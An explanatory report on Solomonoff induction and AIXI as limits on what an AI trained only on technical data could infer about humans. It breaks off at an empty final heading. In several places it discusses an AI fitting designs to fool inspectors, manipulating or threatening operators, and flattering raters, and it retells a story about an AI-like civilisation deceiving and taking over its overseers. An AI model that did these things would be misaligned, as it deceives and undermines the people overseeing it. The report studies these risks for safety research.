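# Solomonoff induction and AIXI as models of what a superintelligent AI could infer about humans

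## What are Solomonoff induction and AIXI, and why do they bear on AI trained without human data?

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It treats every computer program as a possible explanation of the data seen so far, gives shorter programs more weight at the start, and predicts the next piece of data by averaging over the programs that fit. AIXI, an agent that Marcus Hutter based on the same idea in the early 2000s, predicts by Solomonoff induction and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No real computer can run either one, because both assume unlimited computation. People who think about advanced AI use them, openly or tacitly, as ideals of reasoning to judge what a very capable system could work out about a subject from data that contain little direct information about it.

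That judgement has a practical use because some researchers want to train powerful AI on mathematics, physics or engineering and keep out material about humans. Here, *restricted AI* means a system trained on technical or scientific data from which its developers have removed as much material about humans as they can. Whether the restriction achieves anything depends on how much the system could infer about humans from the remaining data.

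### Reasons to keep humans out of the training data

*Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Kumar and Garrabrant, researchers at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the fullest case for the restriction. Their main argument is that audits are more informative when the AI has no good model of what people approve of. Suppose an AI designs a mass transit system for a new city, and people inspect the design before anyone builds it. If the AI has such a model, the design may look good because the AI fitted it to the inspectors. Without one, a design that looks good is better evidence that it is good. Similarly, a high test score is weaker evidence of knowledge if the student studied past tests instead of the material. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that some of the problem remains even without a model of human approval, since developers who repeatedly reject and debug bad-looking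 designs will also select for designs that fool them, but they expect that pressure to be weaker.

Kumar and Garrabrant's other main argument is that mistakes can do more harm when an AI models humans. A bug that flips the sign of an AI's objective does more damage if the objective encodes human preferences than if it is about solving puzzles. An AI trying to hide its activity or manipulate its operators will find this much easier with a good psychological model of them. And if an AI accurately represents human values and cares about them, hostile parties can threaten the things it cares about. Kumar and Garrabrant are less sure of two further worries. Detailed models of people might themselves be beings whose treatment matters morally, and a system that models agents may be slightly more likely to produce agent-like parts of its own.

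STEM AI is a design that applies this caution to training. Its developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would use transparency tools (methods for reading what a network computes internally) to check that it is not reasoning about anything else. The model could be very useful, since protein folding and nanotechnology require no theory of human psychology. But it could not help align other AIs with human wishes, because its safety depends on not thinking about humans. Close human oversight also conflicts with the design, since an overseer who corrects the system's reasoning gives it information about the overseer.

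Kumar and Garrabrant themselves raise a more basic difficulty, which is that even tasks that seem unrelated to people reveal a little about their origins. A transit problem is about moving human bodies, and a collection of abstract puzzles contains traces of whoever designed or chose them. So the restriction removes the most direct source of information about humans but leaves an unknown amount behind. Working out how much a reasoner could extract from the remainder requires an account of the best possible inference from given data, and Solomonoff induction is the best-known candidate.

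### Hypotheses, priors and mixtures

*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) describes a sequence of bits that arrive one at a time, and a *predictor*, a rule that takes the bits so far and gives a probability to each possible next bit. This set-up applies to text, images and instrument readings, since all of them can be coded as bits. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) argues that any problem of inductive inference can be recast as predicting how a sequence continues.

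A *hypothesis*, written $\nu$, is a rule that gives a probability $\nu(x)$ to every finite string of bits $x$. The *environment*, written $\mu$, is the process that really generates the data; the predictor usually does not know which hypothesis matches it. A *prior* is the weight $w(\nu)$ that the predictor gives to each hypothesis before it has seen anything. The weights are positive and add up to at most 1. The *Bayesian mixture* is the weighted average of all the hypotheses:

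$$\xi(x) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,\nu(x)$$

Once data $x$ have come in, each hypothesis has a *posterior*, its weight in the light of the data:

$$w(\nu \mid x) = \frac{w(\nu)\,\nu(x)}{\xi(x)}$$

Each hypothesis's posterior weight is its prior multiplied by the probability it gave to the observed data, rescaled so that all the weights sum to 1. The mixture predicts the next bit by averaging the hypotheses' predictions using these weights, so it never has to settle on a single hypothesis.

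We score a predictor by its *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what then happened. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. A predictor that gives probability 1/2 to the right answer loses 1 bit, one that gives it 1/4 loses 2 bits, and one that gives it probability 1 loses nothing. The losses on successive bits of a string $x$ add up to $-\log_2$ of the probability that the predictor gave to the whole of $x$. *Regret* is the difference between two predictors' total losses on the same data.

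None of this determines which hypotheses to include or how to weigh them. A Bayesian who leaves out the true hypothesis may never learn it. Solomonoff proposed including every hypothesis that a computer could calculate and giving simpler ones more weight.

### Simplicity as program length

A Turing machine is Alan Turing's 1936 model of a computer. It has a tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a fixed table of rules. A *universal Turing machine* can imitate any other Turing machine when given a description of that machine as part of its input. That description is a *program*, which here means a string of bits fed to a universal machine. The *reference machine* is the particular universal machine used to measure program length, and it serves as the programming language.

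The *Kolmogorov complexity* $K(x)$ of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it:

$$K(x) = \min_p\,\{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

Here $U$ is the reference machine and $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$. Rathmanner and Hutter compare a number made of a thousand 9s, which a short loop can print, with a random thousand-digit number, whose shortest program has to contain the digits themselves. The definition extends to hypotheses, where $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes $\nu$'s probabilities.

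The conditional complexity $K(x \mid y)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ when given $y$ as extra input. It is about as large as $K(x)$ if $y$ is unrelated to $x$, and far smaller if $y$ contains much of the information in $x$. The difference, $K(x) - K(x \mid y)$, is the number of bits that $y$ saves in describing $x$, and is called their *algorithmic mutual information*. Kumar and Garrabrant want an AI's knowledge to have little mutual information with human preferences, which can be taken to mean that the training data should save few bits in describing what people want.

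Program length depends on the reference machine. For any string, however intricate, one could design a universal machine with that string built in, so that a one-bit program prints it. Rathmanner and Hutter call this a philosophical nuisance, confined to machines built for the purpose. If a short program on one machine can interpret programs written for another, then a string's complexity on the first machine exceeds its complexity on the second by at most the interpreter's length. They would therefore use only "natural" machines, those without such built-in strings, though they admit that no rigorous definition of natural exists. The choice of machine matters here because a machine with a textbook of human psychology in its instruction set could express facts about humans in short programs. A predictor that used it would give those facts more weight before it saw any data.

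### Solomonoff's mixture

The *universal prior* gives each hypothesis the weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, so each extra bit of program length halves the weight. Rathmanner and Hutter say it reconciles two maxims. It gives every computable hypothesis a nonzero weight, following Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that agrees with the observations, and it gives shorter programs more weight, following William of Ockham's preference for the simplest theory.

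Solomonoff's mixture also has a more direct form that mentions only programs and their output:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The condition $U(p)=x*$ picks out the programs whose output begins with $x$, whatever they print afterwards. The sum takes only minimal programs, those that would no longer print $x$ if one cut bits off the end; otherwise the same program would count again with every possible padding. There is a vivid way to read the result. Feed the reference machine a stream of coin flips in place of a program. Any particular program of length $\ell$ turns up with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so $M(x)$ is the probability that a machine running on pure noise will print something that starts with $x$. To predict, one divides: the weight on the next bit being 0 is $M(x0)/M(x)$. (Some programs print $x$ and then nothing more, so the weights on 0 and 1 can sum to slightly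 less than 1 until one rescales them.)

*Solomonoff induction* is prediction with $M$. In this report, the wider term *ideal inducer* means any Bayesian predictor that has unlimited computation and weighs every computable hypothesis, whatever the exact weights.

Rathmanner and Hutter think that considering every computable hypothesis leaves out almost nothing, since every known physical system follows precise rules that a machine could simulate, given a source of randomness where physics calls for one. Sterkenburg answers that this is still an assumption about the world, and that it is hard to evaluate. The dispute makes little practical difference to inferences about humans, because nobody in the debate over restricted AI argues that people are safe from inference because they are uncomputable.

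### One update by hand

Suppose the data so far are 010101, and we consider only three hypotheses. The program lengths are made up, because real ones depend on the reference machine.

| Hypothesis | Length | Prior weight | Probability it gave to 010101 | Product | Posterior | Probability that the next bit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat 01 | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1 | 64/65,536 | 66% | 1 |
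| Fair coin | 5 bits | 1/32 | 1/64 | 32/65,536 | 33% | 1/2 |
| Print 010101, then zeros | 16 bits | 1/65,536 | 1 | 1/65,536 | 1% | 1 |

The products sum to 97/65,536, and dividing each by that sum gives the posteriors. The probability that the next bit is 0 is then 0.66 + 0.165 + 0.01, or about 0.84.

Before the first bit, the fair coin had about 97% of the weight because its program is so short. Each bit halved the coin's product and left the other two unchanged. After five bits the coin and "repeat 01" had equal weight, and the sixth put "repeat 01" ahead by two to one. The mixture loses about 0.26 bits if the seventh bit is 0 and 2.6 bits if it is 1. A 1 would also rule out every hypothesis except the coin.

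"Repeat 01" and "print 010101, then zeros" fit the data so far equally well, and both give 0 as the next bit, so no observation can separate them before the eighth bit. The shorter program still has 64 times the weight of the other, entirely because it is six bits shorter. When the data fit two hypotheses equally well, their relative weight depends only on the prior. A reasoner with very little data about humans would rely on its prior in the same way for much of what it concluded about them.

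A sum over deterministic programs can represent a fair coin through a program that copies the rest of its input tape to the output. If that program is 5 bits long, printing 010101 requires those six bits after it on the tape, which makes a minimal program of 11 bits with weight $2^{-11}$. This matches the table's figure for the coin, 1/32 times 1/64. Rathmanner and Hutter give the general result that the sum over programs and the mixture over probabilistic hypotheses agree up to a constant factor.

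### From predicting to acting

A Solomonoff predictor watches. Its predictions do not change what comes next, and it has no say in what it gets to see. AIXI acts, and what it observes depends on what it does. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the agent in one line. In each cycle $k$ it takes an action $a_k$ and then receives an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$, a number, until its lifetime ends at cycle $m$. It chooses

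$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right.

- The last sum is Solomonoff's. Each $q$ is a program for a possible environment, which takes the agent's actions as input and returns observations and rewards. Only programs that reproduce the entire history count, each with weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$. A program that got any past observation wrong drops out, and this is all the learning AIXI does.
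- The bracket $[r_k+\cdots+r_m]$ is the total reward from now to the end.
- The alternating $\max$ and $\sum$ signs are the planning. Each $\sum$ averages over what the environment might return, and each $\max$ assumes that the agent will then choose its best action, knowing what it has seen by that time. A chess program searches in much the same way, except that it puts an opponent's best reply where AIXI puts an average.
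- The $\arg\max$ at the front returns the action at the root of the best plan.

Hutter stresses that AIXI is "born" with essentially no knowledge of our world, and that a robot with AIXI for a brain would at first need a teacher to keep it from running out of battery. Anything AIXI knows about people must therefore come from its observations and rewards, or follow from its prior.

What a restricted AI can learn about people depends partly on whether it only observes or also acts. A model trained once on a fixed set of physics papers is in the predictor's position and can learn only from what those papers contain. A system that proposes designs, gets ratings and tries again is closer to AIXI. If the ratings come from people, they are data about people, and the system can vary its proposals to find out what the raters like. Excluding human material from the training set would not eliminate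 this source of data. Hutter lists manipulating or threatening the teacher for more reward among the social questions about AIXI, most of which he regards as unexplored. He also considers prediction in environments that do not react essentially solved, but describes some of the optimality results for AIXI as weaker than one would like.

### A ceiling or a forecast

People put these ideals to two different uses, and much of the disagreement about restricted AI comes from sliding between them.

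Solomonoff induction and AIXI set a ceiling on what any system could infer. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter treat AIXI as the perfect agent, which fixes the upper limit of their measure of intelligence. That measure is an agent's average performance over all computable environments, with simpler ones counting for more. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues also use AIXI as a limit, placing superintelligence below it on a continuum and expecting real systems to approach it only from below. They add that a trained model has to be compared with AIXI given the same training data, and that a specialised system may do better than AIXI on a particular benchmark, because AIXI's advantage is guaranteed only as the range of tasks grows broad. A program with human psychology built in could out-predict an ideal inducer that had only physics papers to go on,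 so the ceiling applies to systems that start without such knowledge.

An ideal inducer sets an upper limit on what any network could infer from a data set. If it could not tell whether the people who made the data set were easily flattered, for example, developers need not worry that a more capable network will infer this from the same data. But showing that an ideal inducer could tell would not establish whether any system someone might build could do the same.

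Using the ideal as a *forecast* of what a superintelligence would in fact infer requires a further premise, that a sufficiently capable system comes close to the ideal on the question at issue. Hutter's *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) describes AIXI as the "gold standard" for practical programs to aim at, but a standard can be worth aiming at without any system coming close to it. Genewein and colleagues say that a significant gap remains between AIXI theory and present practice. Sterkenburg notes that researchers now regularly use Solomonoff induction in attempts to explain deep learning, but is critical of using it as an ideal for developing machine-learning methods at all.

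*A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (Yudkowsky, 2021) likens Solomonoff's advance to Claude Shannon's work on computer chess. But Shannon's perfect player needed only a finite, though enormous, amount of computation, and he could also describe a weaker player that a real machine might run. In a comment on the dialogue, a reader called gjm lists the stages between having no idea how to solve a problem and having a program that runs on real hardware: a solution that needs infinite computation, then one that needs a superexponentially large amount, then one that would use up the matter of the universe, then one a few orders of magnitude beyond present means. Solomonoff induction reaches the first stage. That is enough to use it as a ceiling on what an AI could infer, but using it to forecast what a real AI will infer assumes that the remaining stages can be reached,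 or that a real system can reach much the same conclusions by a method that needs less computation.

The claim that a superintelligence trained only on physics papers would deduce how to manipulate its operators can be read in two ways. As a claim about the limit of what could be inferred, it means that the papers contain enough information for the deduction, and one could test it by asking what can be inferred from the papers about the people who wrote them. As a forecast, it also means that some system people could build would make the deduction with the computation it has.

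## What does the ideal inducer guarantee?

Solomonoff induction can serve as a ceiling on inference because its total error is limited. The limit depends on the complexity of the environment that produces the data and does not grow with the amount of data.

### The error bound

The Bayesian mixture $\xi(x)$ is a sum of terms $w(\nu)\,\nu(x)$, none of them negative, and one of the terms belongs to the true environment $\mu$. A sum of this kind is at least as large as any single term in it, so

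$$\xi(x) \ge w(\mu)\,\mu(x)$$

Mathematicians call this property *domination*. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides turns the probabilities into log losses and reverses the inequality:

$$-\log_2 \xi(x) \;\le\; -\log_2 \mu(x) \;-\; \log_2 w(\mu)$$

The left side is the mixture's total loss on the data. The first term on the right is the total loss of a predictor that used $\mu$ from the start. The mixture's regret is therefore at most $-\log_2 w(\mu)$, which is $K(\mu)$ bits under the universal prior. The same argument works for every hypothesis in the mixture, true or false, and for every finite string, even one picked by an adversary.

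The earlier three-hypothesis example confirms this. The mixture gave 010101 a probability of 97/65,536, a loss of about 9.4 bits. "Repeat 01" had no loss, so the regret against it is about 9.4 bits, within the 10-bit limit set by its program length. The fair coin had a loss of 6 bits, so the regret against it is about 3.4 bits, within its 5-bit limit.

Now suppose that $\mu$ really does generate the data, and average the regret over everything it might generate. The average splits into one term per step, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is the extra log loss one expects at that step from using the predicted probabilities in place of the true ones. By a standard inequality, this divergence (in natural logarithms) is never smaller than the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of probabilities. Converting from base 2 to natural logarithms brings in a factor of $\ln 2$,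 about 0.693, and the result is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{a \in \{0,1\}} \big(\xi(a \mid x_{<t}) - \mu(a \mid x_{<t})\big)^2\right] \;\le\; \ln 2 \cdot K(\mu)$$

Here $x_{<t}$ stands for the bits before step $t$. The right-hand side doesn't depend on the number of steps, so the sum stays finite even over infinitely many steps. Since its terms are positive, they must shrink towards zero, so the predictions converge to the true probabilities.

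If the shortest program for the environment is 1,000 bits long, the total squared error over the environment's whole lifetime is at most about 693. A prediction that puts all the probability on a bit that could not occur adds 2 to this total. A prediction that is off by 0.1 adds 0.02, so the expected number of predictions that far off is at most about 35,000, whether the environment produces a million bits or a trillion.

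The guarantee is even simpler when the data follow a deterministic rule. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states it as a limit of $K(x)$ errors on a sequence $x$. This limit follows if we count an error whenever the true next bit got a probability of 1/2 or less. Each error then adds at least 1 bit of log loss, and the total log loss is at most $K(x)$ because the true rule has zero log loss.

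The bound limits the total error but not when the errors occur. For example, an environment might print a million zeros and then 500 bits with no pattern. Its complexity is a little over 520 bits: 500 for the patternless part, about 20 to specify the number of zeros, and some overhead. An ideal inducer predicts almost perfectly for a million steps and then does no better than chance on the last 500. Its average error is still tiny, and its total error stays within the bound.

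The guarantee has a serious gap for a restricted AI. If only a few hundred bits of a long technical record depend on facts about people, and the complexity of the whole record is thousands of bits, the theorem allows the inducer to get all of those few hundred wrong. Predicting the physics in the record well doesn't guarantee that the inducer will predict the first remarks about people well. The bound alone is not enough to determine what an ideal inducer would conclude from data in which people hardly appear.

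### Changing the reference machine

The bound contains $K(\mu)$, and $K$ depends on the reference machine. The *invariance theorem* limits this dependence. For any two universal machines $U$ and $V$ there is a constant $c$ such that, for every string $x$,

$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c$$

This follows from applying the earlier point about interpreters in both directions, where $c$ is the length of the longer interpreter. Since $c$ does not depend on $x$, changing the machine raises the error bound by at most $c \ln 2$.

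That constant can be larger than the data set. If the interpreter takes 10 million bits, a little over a megabyte, the bound on total squared error rises by about 6.9 million. The total squared error on one million bits of data cannot exceed 2 million, even if every prediction is completely wrong, so the new bound does not rule out any possible result.

Sterkenburg explains that the theorem's guarantee depends on whether one fixes the machines or the data first. If one fixes two machines and lets the data grow, the difference in complexity per bit between them vanishes in the long run. But for data fixed in advance, one can choose two machines that make the complexities differ by any amount. Even in the long run, two versions of Solomonoff induction need not converge on the same predictions for every sequence. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter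 and Sutherland (2026) state that a suitable choice of machine can distribute the prior probability over strings of any given length in any way.

A corpus of physics papers is finite, and developers fix it before anyone asks what an ideal inducer would infer from it. This puts them in the worse of Sterkenburg's two situations. The question of what Solomonoff induction would infer about humans from this corpus has no definite answer until someone specifies the universal Turing machine.

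### Agents with unlucky priors

A predictor with a poor reference machine eventually recovers because the data keep coming whatever it predicts, but an agent may never recover. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove that no invariance theorem can hold for AIXI. They do this by constructing priors under which AIXI permanently behaves badly.

The most striking of these is the *dogmatic prior*, which can be built around any computable policy (a rule that picks an action for every possible history), however foolish. It adds an environment that behaves exactly as the ordinary universal mixture predicts while the agent follows the policy. Once the agent deviates, the environment gives zero reward forever, an outcome Leike and Hutter call "hell". This environment gets 100 times the weight of the ordinary mixture. The result is still a legitimate universal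 prior because every computable environment keeps a positive weight.

While the agent follows the policy, the hell environment and the ordinary mixture assign the same probability to everything it observes, so no observation can change the odds from 100 to 1 in favor of the hell environment. Any departure from the policy therefore has an expected value of at most 1/101 of the maximum reward. If the expected value of following the policy is more than 1/100 of the maximum, AIXI calculates that it should keep following the policy, and it never tries anything else.

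Leike and Hutter illustrate this with a prediction game that gives a reward of 1 for each correct bit. If the policy gets every third bit right, it receives a third of the maximum reward. That is far above the threshold, so a dogmatic AIXI sticks to the policy and scores worse than random guessing. The trap depends on the threat of losing future reward, so an AIXI that considers only the next reward escapes it and plays this game well.

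The result is awkward because the distortion is so small in program length. By Leike and Hutter's formula, programs for the original machine need only about 7 extra bits to run on the dogmatic one in this example. Those bits would add less than 5 to a pure predictor's lifetime error bound. But they can keep an agent that would otherwise learn the game from ever exploring it, because the agent could refute its false belief only by taking actions that the belief rules out.

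Leike and Hutter also construct an *indifference prior* for an agent with a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps. Every program on the prior's reference machine begins with an $m$-bit key that scrambles the agent's actions before the environment receives them. When the agent averages over all keys, its actions make no difference to what it expects to see, so every policy looks equally good. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes a prior that stops AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on computing time and program length, from acting at all.

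These priors are artificial, and Leike and Hutter say that nobody should regard the universal machines that define them as natural. But they have no definition of a natural machine. They report that Markus Müller tried to find one by letting universal machines simulate one another at random and looking for a stable distribution over machines, but no such distribution exists. Requiring a machine to have short interpreters to and from some standard machine would still leave the standard to be chosen.

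Legg and Hutter's intelligence scale weights environments by a universal prior, and AIXI ranks first only if it uses the same prior. With a different prior, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. A policy of doing nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the scale's prior is defined by a suitable universal Turing machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, though they allow that it may still serve as a gold standard.

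With any universal prior, AIXI is still guaranteed to learn to predict the rewards of the actions it takes, but it may learn nothing about the actions it avoids. How much an ideal agent learns about people therefore depends on how much it experiments on them. For example, if human raters score AIXI's designs, it might learn precisely how they score plain, competent designs but never discover that they also reward flattery, because it never flattered them.

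Adding exploration helps. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends methods such as Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one environment at random from its posterior and acts for a time as though it were the true one. Leike and Hutter discuss another explorer, BayesExp, whose average performance approaches the optimum for any reference machine. However, BayesExp has to take actions that it has good reason to think are extremely harmful or dangerous. Assuming that a superintelligent agent would learn everything it could about its operators therefore means assuming that it would explore a good deal, possibly in ways the operators would notice.

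### Does the bound justify Occam's razor?

Advocates of Solomonoff induction often argue that the error bound vindicates Occam's razor. The method favours short programs and provably learns any computable environment, so preferring simplicity seems mathematically justified.

Sterkenburg objects that it is unclear what the preference for simplicity contributes. The proof needs domination, and domination holds for any set of positive weights. In the three-hypothesis example, the fair coin had a prior weight of 1/32, and "print 010101, then zeros" had 1/65,536. If we swap the two weights, the mixture still has limited regret against both, but the limit is now 16 bits against the coin and 5 against the contrived program. The swap changes which environment the inducer learns quickly, but it will still learn either.

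Occam's razor has some support here, because any universal prior favours short programs in a weak sense. The weights sum to at most 1, so only finitely many programs can have a weight above any given positive level, and very long programs must have very little weight. But this doesn't constrain how the prior ranks the first billion programs, and inference from a real data set depends heavily on that ranking.

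Sterkenburg also points out that every probability distribution corresponds to a code in which more probable strings have shorter codewords. Every prior is therefore a simplicity prior in some language. It is circular to defend a prior because it favours simple hypotheses if "simple" means "short in the language that goes with this prior". An independent reason for choosing the language would avoid the circularity, but the error bound does not provide one. Any argument that a superintelligence would settle on a certain theory of its makers because that theory is the simplest also needs such a reason.

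### Simplicity from a vantage point

Ebtekar and colleagues concede that simplicity has no absolute meaning, and they also deny that experience could tell us which kind of simplicity to prefer. Their example is a function that takes whole numbers from 0 to 18 and returns numbers in the same range. We learn that it sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. What does it do to 0? Almost everyone guesses 0. But about 288 quintillion functions agree with the three observations, and they divide equally among the 19 possible answers. One of them is

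$$f(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11) \pmod{19}$$

which sends 0 to 9. It is no use replying that straight lines have served us well in the past, because the step from past problems to the next one is itself an inference from seen cases to unseen ones, and the same count applies to it. This is a version of the *No Free Lunch* theorems: with no initial bias of any kind, no learner does better than chance on average.

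So a learner needs a bias from somewhere. Ebtekar and colleagues propose favouring predictors that are *accessible*, meaning that someone in the learner's position could specify them briefly. They illustrate this with ways of pointing to the text of *Hamlet*. A reader who has nothing needs the full text, one with a decompression program needs only the compressed file, one with an internet connection needs only a short download command, and one who knows the play by heart needs only the title. The length of the shortest pointer depends on what the reader already has. Everything a reasoner already has is its *information vantage point*.

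Mathematically, the vantage point is a universal machine $U$ with an extra tape, $q$, that holds all the background information. Programs can read from $q$, and their length counts only what is not already there. Using a programming language therefore adds almost nothing to a program's length if the language's interpreter is on the tape. This partly resolves the dispute over reference machines. One must still choose $U$, but Ebtekar and colleagues argue that one can pick a plain machine that makes the constants in their theorems small, and put everything specific to the reasoner into $q$.

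Their main theorem compares $M^q$, which is Solomonoff induction with access to $q$, with any rival predictor whose code is $p$:

$$L(M^q, x) - L(\mu_p, x) \;\le\; I^q(p : x) + c$$

Here $L$ is total log loss on the data $x$, $\mu_p$ is the rival, and $c$ is a constant that depends only on $U$. The term $I^q(p:x)$ is a form of algorithmic mutual information, the number of bits that someone who already has $q$ saves in predicting $x$ when also given the rival's code.

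The proof uses domination again. An inducer given the rival's code, $p$, can run the rival as one of its hypotheses, so it does at least as well as the rival, up to a constant. Also giving it $q$ worsens its predictions by at most another constant. The rival therefore can't do better than an inducer given both $p$ and $q$ by more than a constant. What $p$ adds is defined as that inducer's advantage over one given only $q$.

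The older bound depended on the length of the rival's whole program, while this one depends only on how much information the program contains about the data. Suppose a rival is 10 million bits long, nearly all of it software and tables unrelated to the case, and contains 2,000 bits of information about the data. Under the older bound, it could beat the ideal inducer by up to 10 million bits, but under the new one, by only about 2,000. Likewise, a program with human psychology built in can beat an ideal inducer only by as much as the information its psychology contains about the data in question.

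A second theorem rules out inventing such a rival without already having the information, except by luck. Suppose a program of $r$ bits, with access to $q$ and unlimited coin flips, writes the rival's code. On average, the code contains at most about $r$ bits of information about $x$ beyond what $q$ already contains. It can contain more by luck, but the chance of $k$ further bits falls as $2^{-k}$, so ten further bits occur about once in a thousand tries.

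A short program can't get round this by printing every possible text, even though one of those texts would be an accurate account of human psychology. Ebtekar and colleagues explain why using Jorge Luis Borges's Library of Babel, which holds every possible 410-page book. Directions to a particular book in it are as long as the book. The library as a whole contains no information about humans, and neither does a simulator that can run every possible mind, unless something picks out the human ones.

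These theorems have limits that matter for the use people want to make of them.

- They do not promise accuracy. Ebtekar and colleagues say plainly that they cannot be sure $M^q$ will predict well, only that no realistic alternative will predict much better. Nor do they show that short programs are more likely to be true, so they leave Sterkenburg's point about the original theorem standing and offer a different reason for the bias.
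- The step from "no short program can create the information" to "no engineer can" assumes that engineers are themselves physical systems that a computer could simulate.
- The regret theorem holds for log loss, under which a predictor can hedge. If it has to commit to 0 or 1 each time and pays for each mistake, there are sequences on which it gets every bit wrong, while either "always 0" or "always 1" is right at least half the time. No computer could generate such a sequence, and Ebtekar and colleagues doubt that one would arise naturally.
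- $M^q$ has unlimited time. By Hilary Putnam's diagonal argument no computable predictor can match it against all computable rivals, and Ebtekar and colleagues leave a time-limited notion of accessibility to future work.

Even so, changing the question is useful, because developers can at least investigate whether the information is on the tape, while nobody can determine whether a theory of human nature is simple in some absolute sense.

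### The vantage point of a restricted AI

Ebtekar and colleagues give the example of an AI program that runs inside a computer and interacts with the world through a command line. Its vantage point includes the commands available to it, every connected storage device and network, and its own code. They stress that the engineer who builds the system, not the AI, chooses all of this.

The training set is therefore only part of the evidence available to a restricted AI, and filtering the papers leaves the rest in place. For an ideal inducer in its position, the tape would also hold the network's architecture and the source code that trains and runs it, including any names and comments the programmers left there, as well as the software libraries, the operating system, and the data's file formats, with their alphabets, units and dates. If the system reads text, the tape would also hold its tokenizer,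 the table that splits text into pieces, which developers usually build from a large sample of human writing.

A ceiling on what a system could infer should count everything the system could conceivably reach, including its own source code, even though a working network may have no way to read it. Leaving something out would put the ceiling too low. How much of the source code is about people is harder to judge. Ebtekar and colleagues raise this question for the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, and leave it open. Part of the design may be a historical accident, and part may follow from the task of predicting language. The accidental parts would carry more information about the people who made them than the parts any good engineer would have reached from the task, although the task is itself a human one.

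If the system has a network connection, a short command can fetch a psychology textbook, which makes facts about humans as accessible as facts about electrons. The content of the training set then hardly affects the upper limit on what the system could infer about humans.

Developers' choices also add information, but one can bound how much. Ebtekar and colleagues also show that a self-contained instruction of $k$ bits adds at most about $k$ bits of information about the data. Suppose a team trains 1,024 versions of a restricted model and keeps the one that its human testers like best. Specifying which version won takes 10 bits, so the selection can give the system at most about 10 bits of information about the testers' tastes. If the team repeats this every day for a year, the limit rises to about 3,650 bits. A developer could therefore keep count of how much information might enter through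 repeated rejection and debugging, which Kumar and Garrabrant worry about.

Finally, it matters whether the technical corpus counts as the start of one long sequence or as background for a new one. Ebtekar and colleagues compare the two treatments on a history of $n$ zeros. An inducer that treats the next bit as a continuation becomes nearly certain of another zero as $n$ grows. One that starts afresh, with the zeros on its tape, always assigns substantial probability to a 1, since the new sequence may follow a different rule. Starting afresh gives a separate guarantee for each new episode but a weaker guarantee for the total across episodes.

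A restricted AI reaches such a boundary when it finishes training and meets its first human user. If it treats the conversation as a continuation of the corpus, it will predict the user's behavior from patterns in texts such as physics papers, and its predictions may be badly wrong for a while. If it treats the conversation as a new episode, its first predictions will be less confident, and the theorem will bound its regret on the conversation alone.

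## What could an ideal reasoner learn about humans from sparse data?

We cannot tell from the error bound how much an ideal inducer would learn from its first few observations of a new subject. The best-known attempt to imagine this is a short story, *That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008). It is the source of the claim that a superintelligence watching an apple fall would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, within three frames of video.

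### The story and the claim

In the story, the average person has an IQ of 140 and scientists of Einstein's ability are common. One day, stars across the galaxy start to brighten or dim by a factor of exactly 256, one star a second, timed so that the changes reach Earth in sequence. Scientists read the changes as a string of bits, which stops after about a month and a half, at 4,194,304 bits. The bits fall into groups of 32, and each group resembles the one 512 groups later, so the scientists lay the groups out as a grid 512 wide and 256 deep.

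Two theories remain after years of analysis. One treats the grid as a picture projected from a five-dimensional space, and the other as a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change by a fixed rule. To avoid fitting theories to data already seen, teachers show bright students only the first 32 rows and test their models on the other 224. A second grid arrives ten years later, and its first 128 bits fit small movements in the five-dimensional space, which is enough to rule out the automaton theory. The third grid reveals accelerations. By the fifth, the physicists' equations predict almost all the new data.

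The senders turn out to be tentacled aliens who run our universe as a simulation. Human evolutionary psychologists work out how such creatures might have evolved, guess at their psychology and plan how to win their trust. Humanity gets access to the aliens' internet, tricks someone into mixing proteins that arrive by post, and builds nanomachines in the aliens' world. The takeover lasts three of the aliens' days, or half a billion human years. The humans stand for an AI and the aliens for the people who run it. The humans guess at the aliens' psychology only after millennia of frames in which the senders move objects and make signs, not from the first grids alone.

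Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein did not come close to using his data efficiently. He writes that a Bayesian superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have invented general relativity by the third frame, and might guess it from the first if it also saw a bent blade of grass. He claims only that general relativity would be a hypothesis "under direct consideration", possibly ranked below Newton's mechanics.

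In one sense the claim is trivially true of an ideal inducer, which gives every computable hypothesis some weight before it sees the first frame. The claim is informative only if "direct consideration" means a noticeable share of the weight, or if the superintelligence is a limited reasoner that has to think of a theory before it can weigh it. Yudkowsky seems to have the limited reasoner in mind, since he argues that our own civilization would think of the theory if it had ten years for each frame. He puts the formal limit far higher, at what one could learn by simulating every simple universe and looking for Earths where the stars flicker in the observed order. He would bet, though not at extreme odds, that no superintelligence will come anywhere near that limit.

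### A physicist's objections

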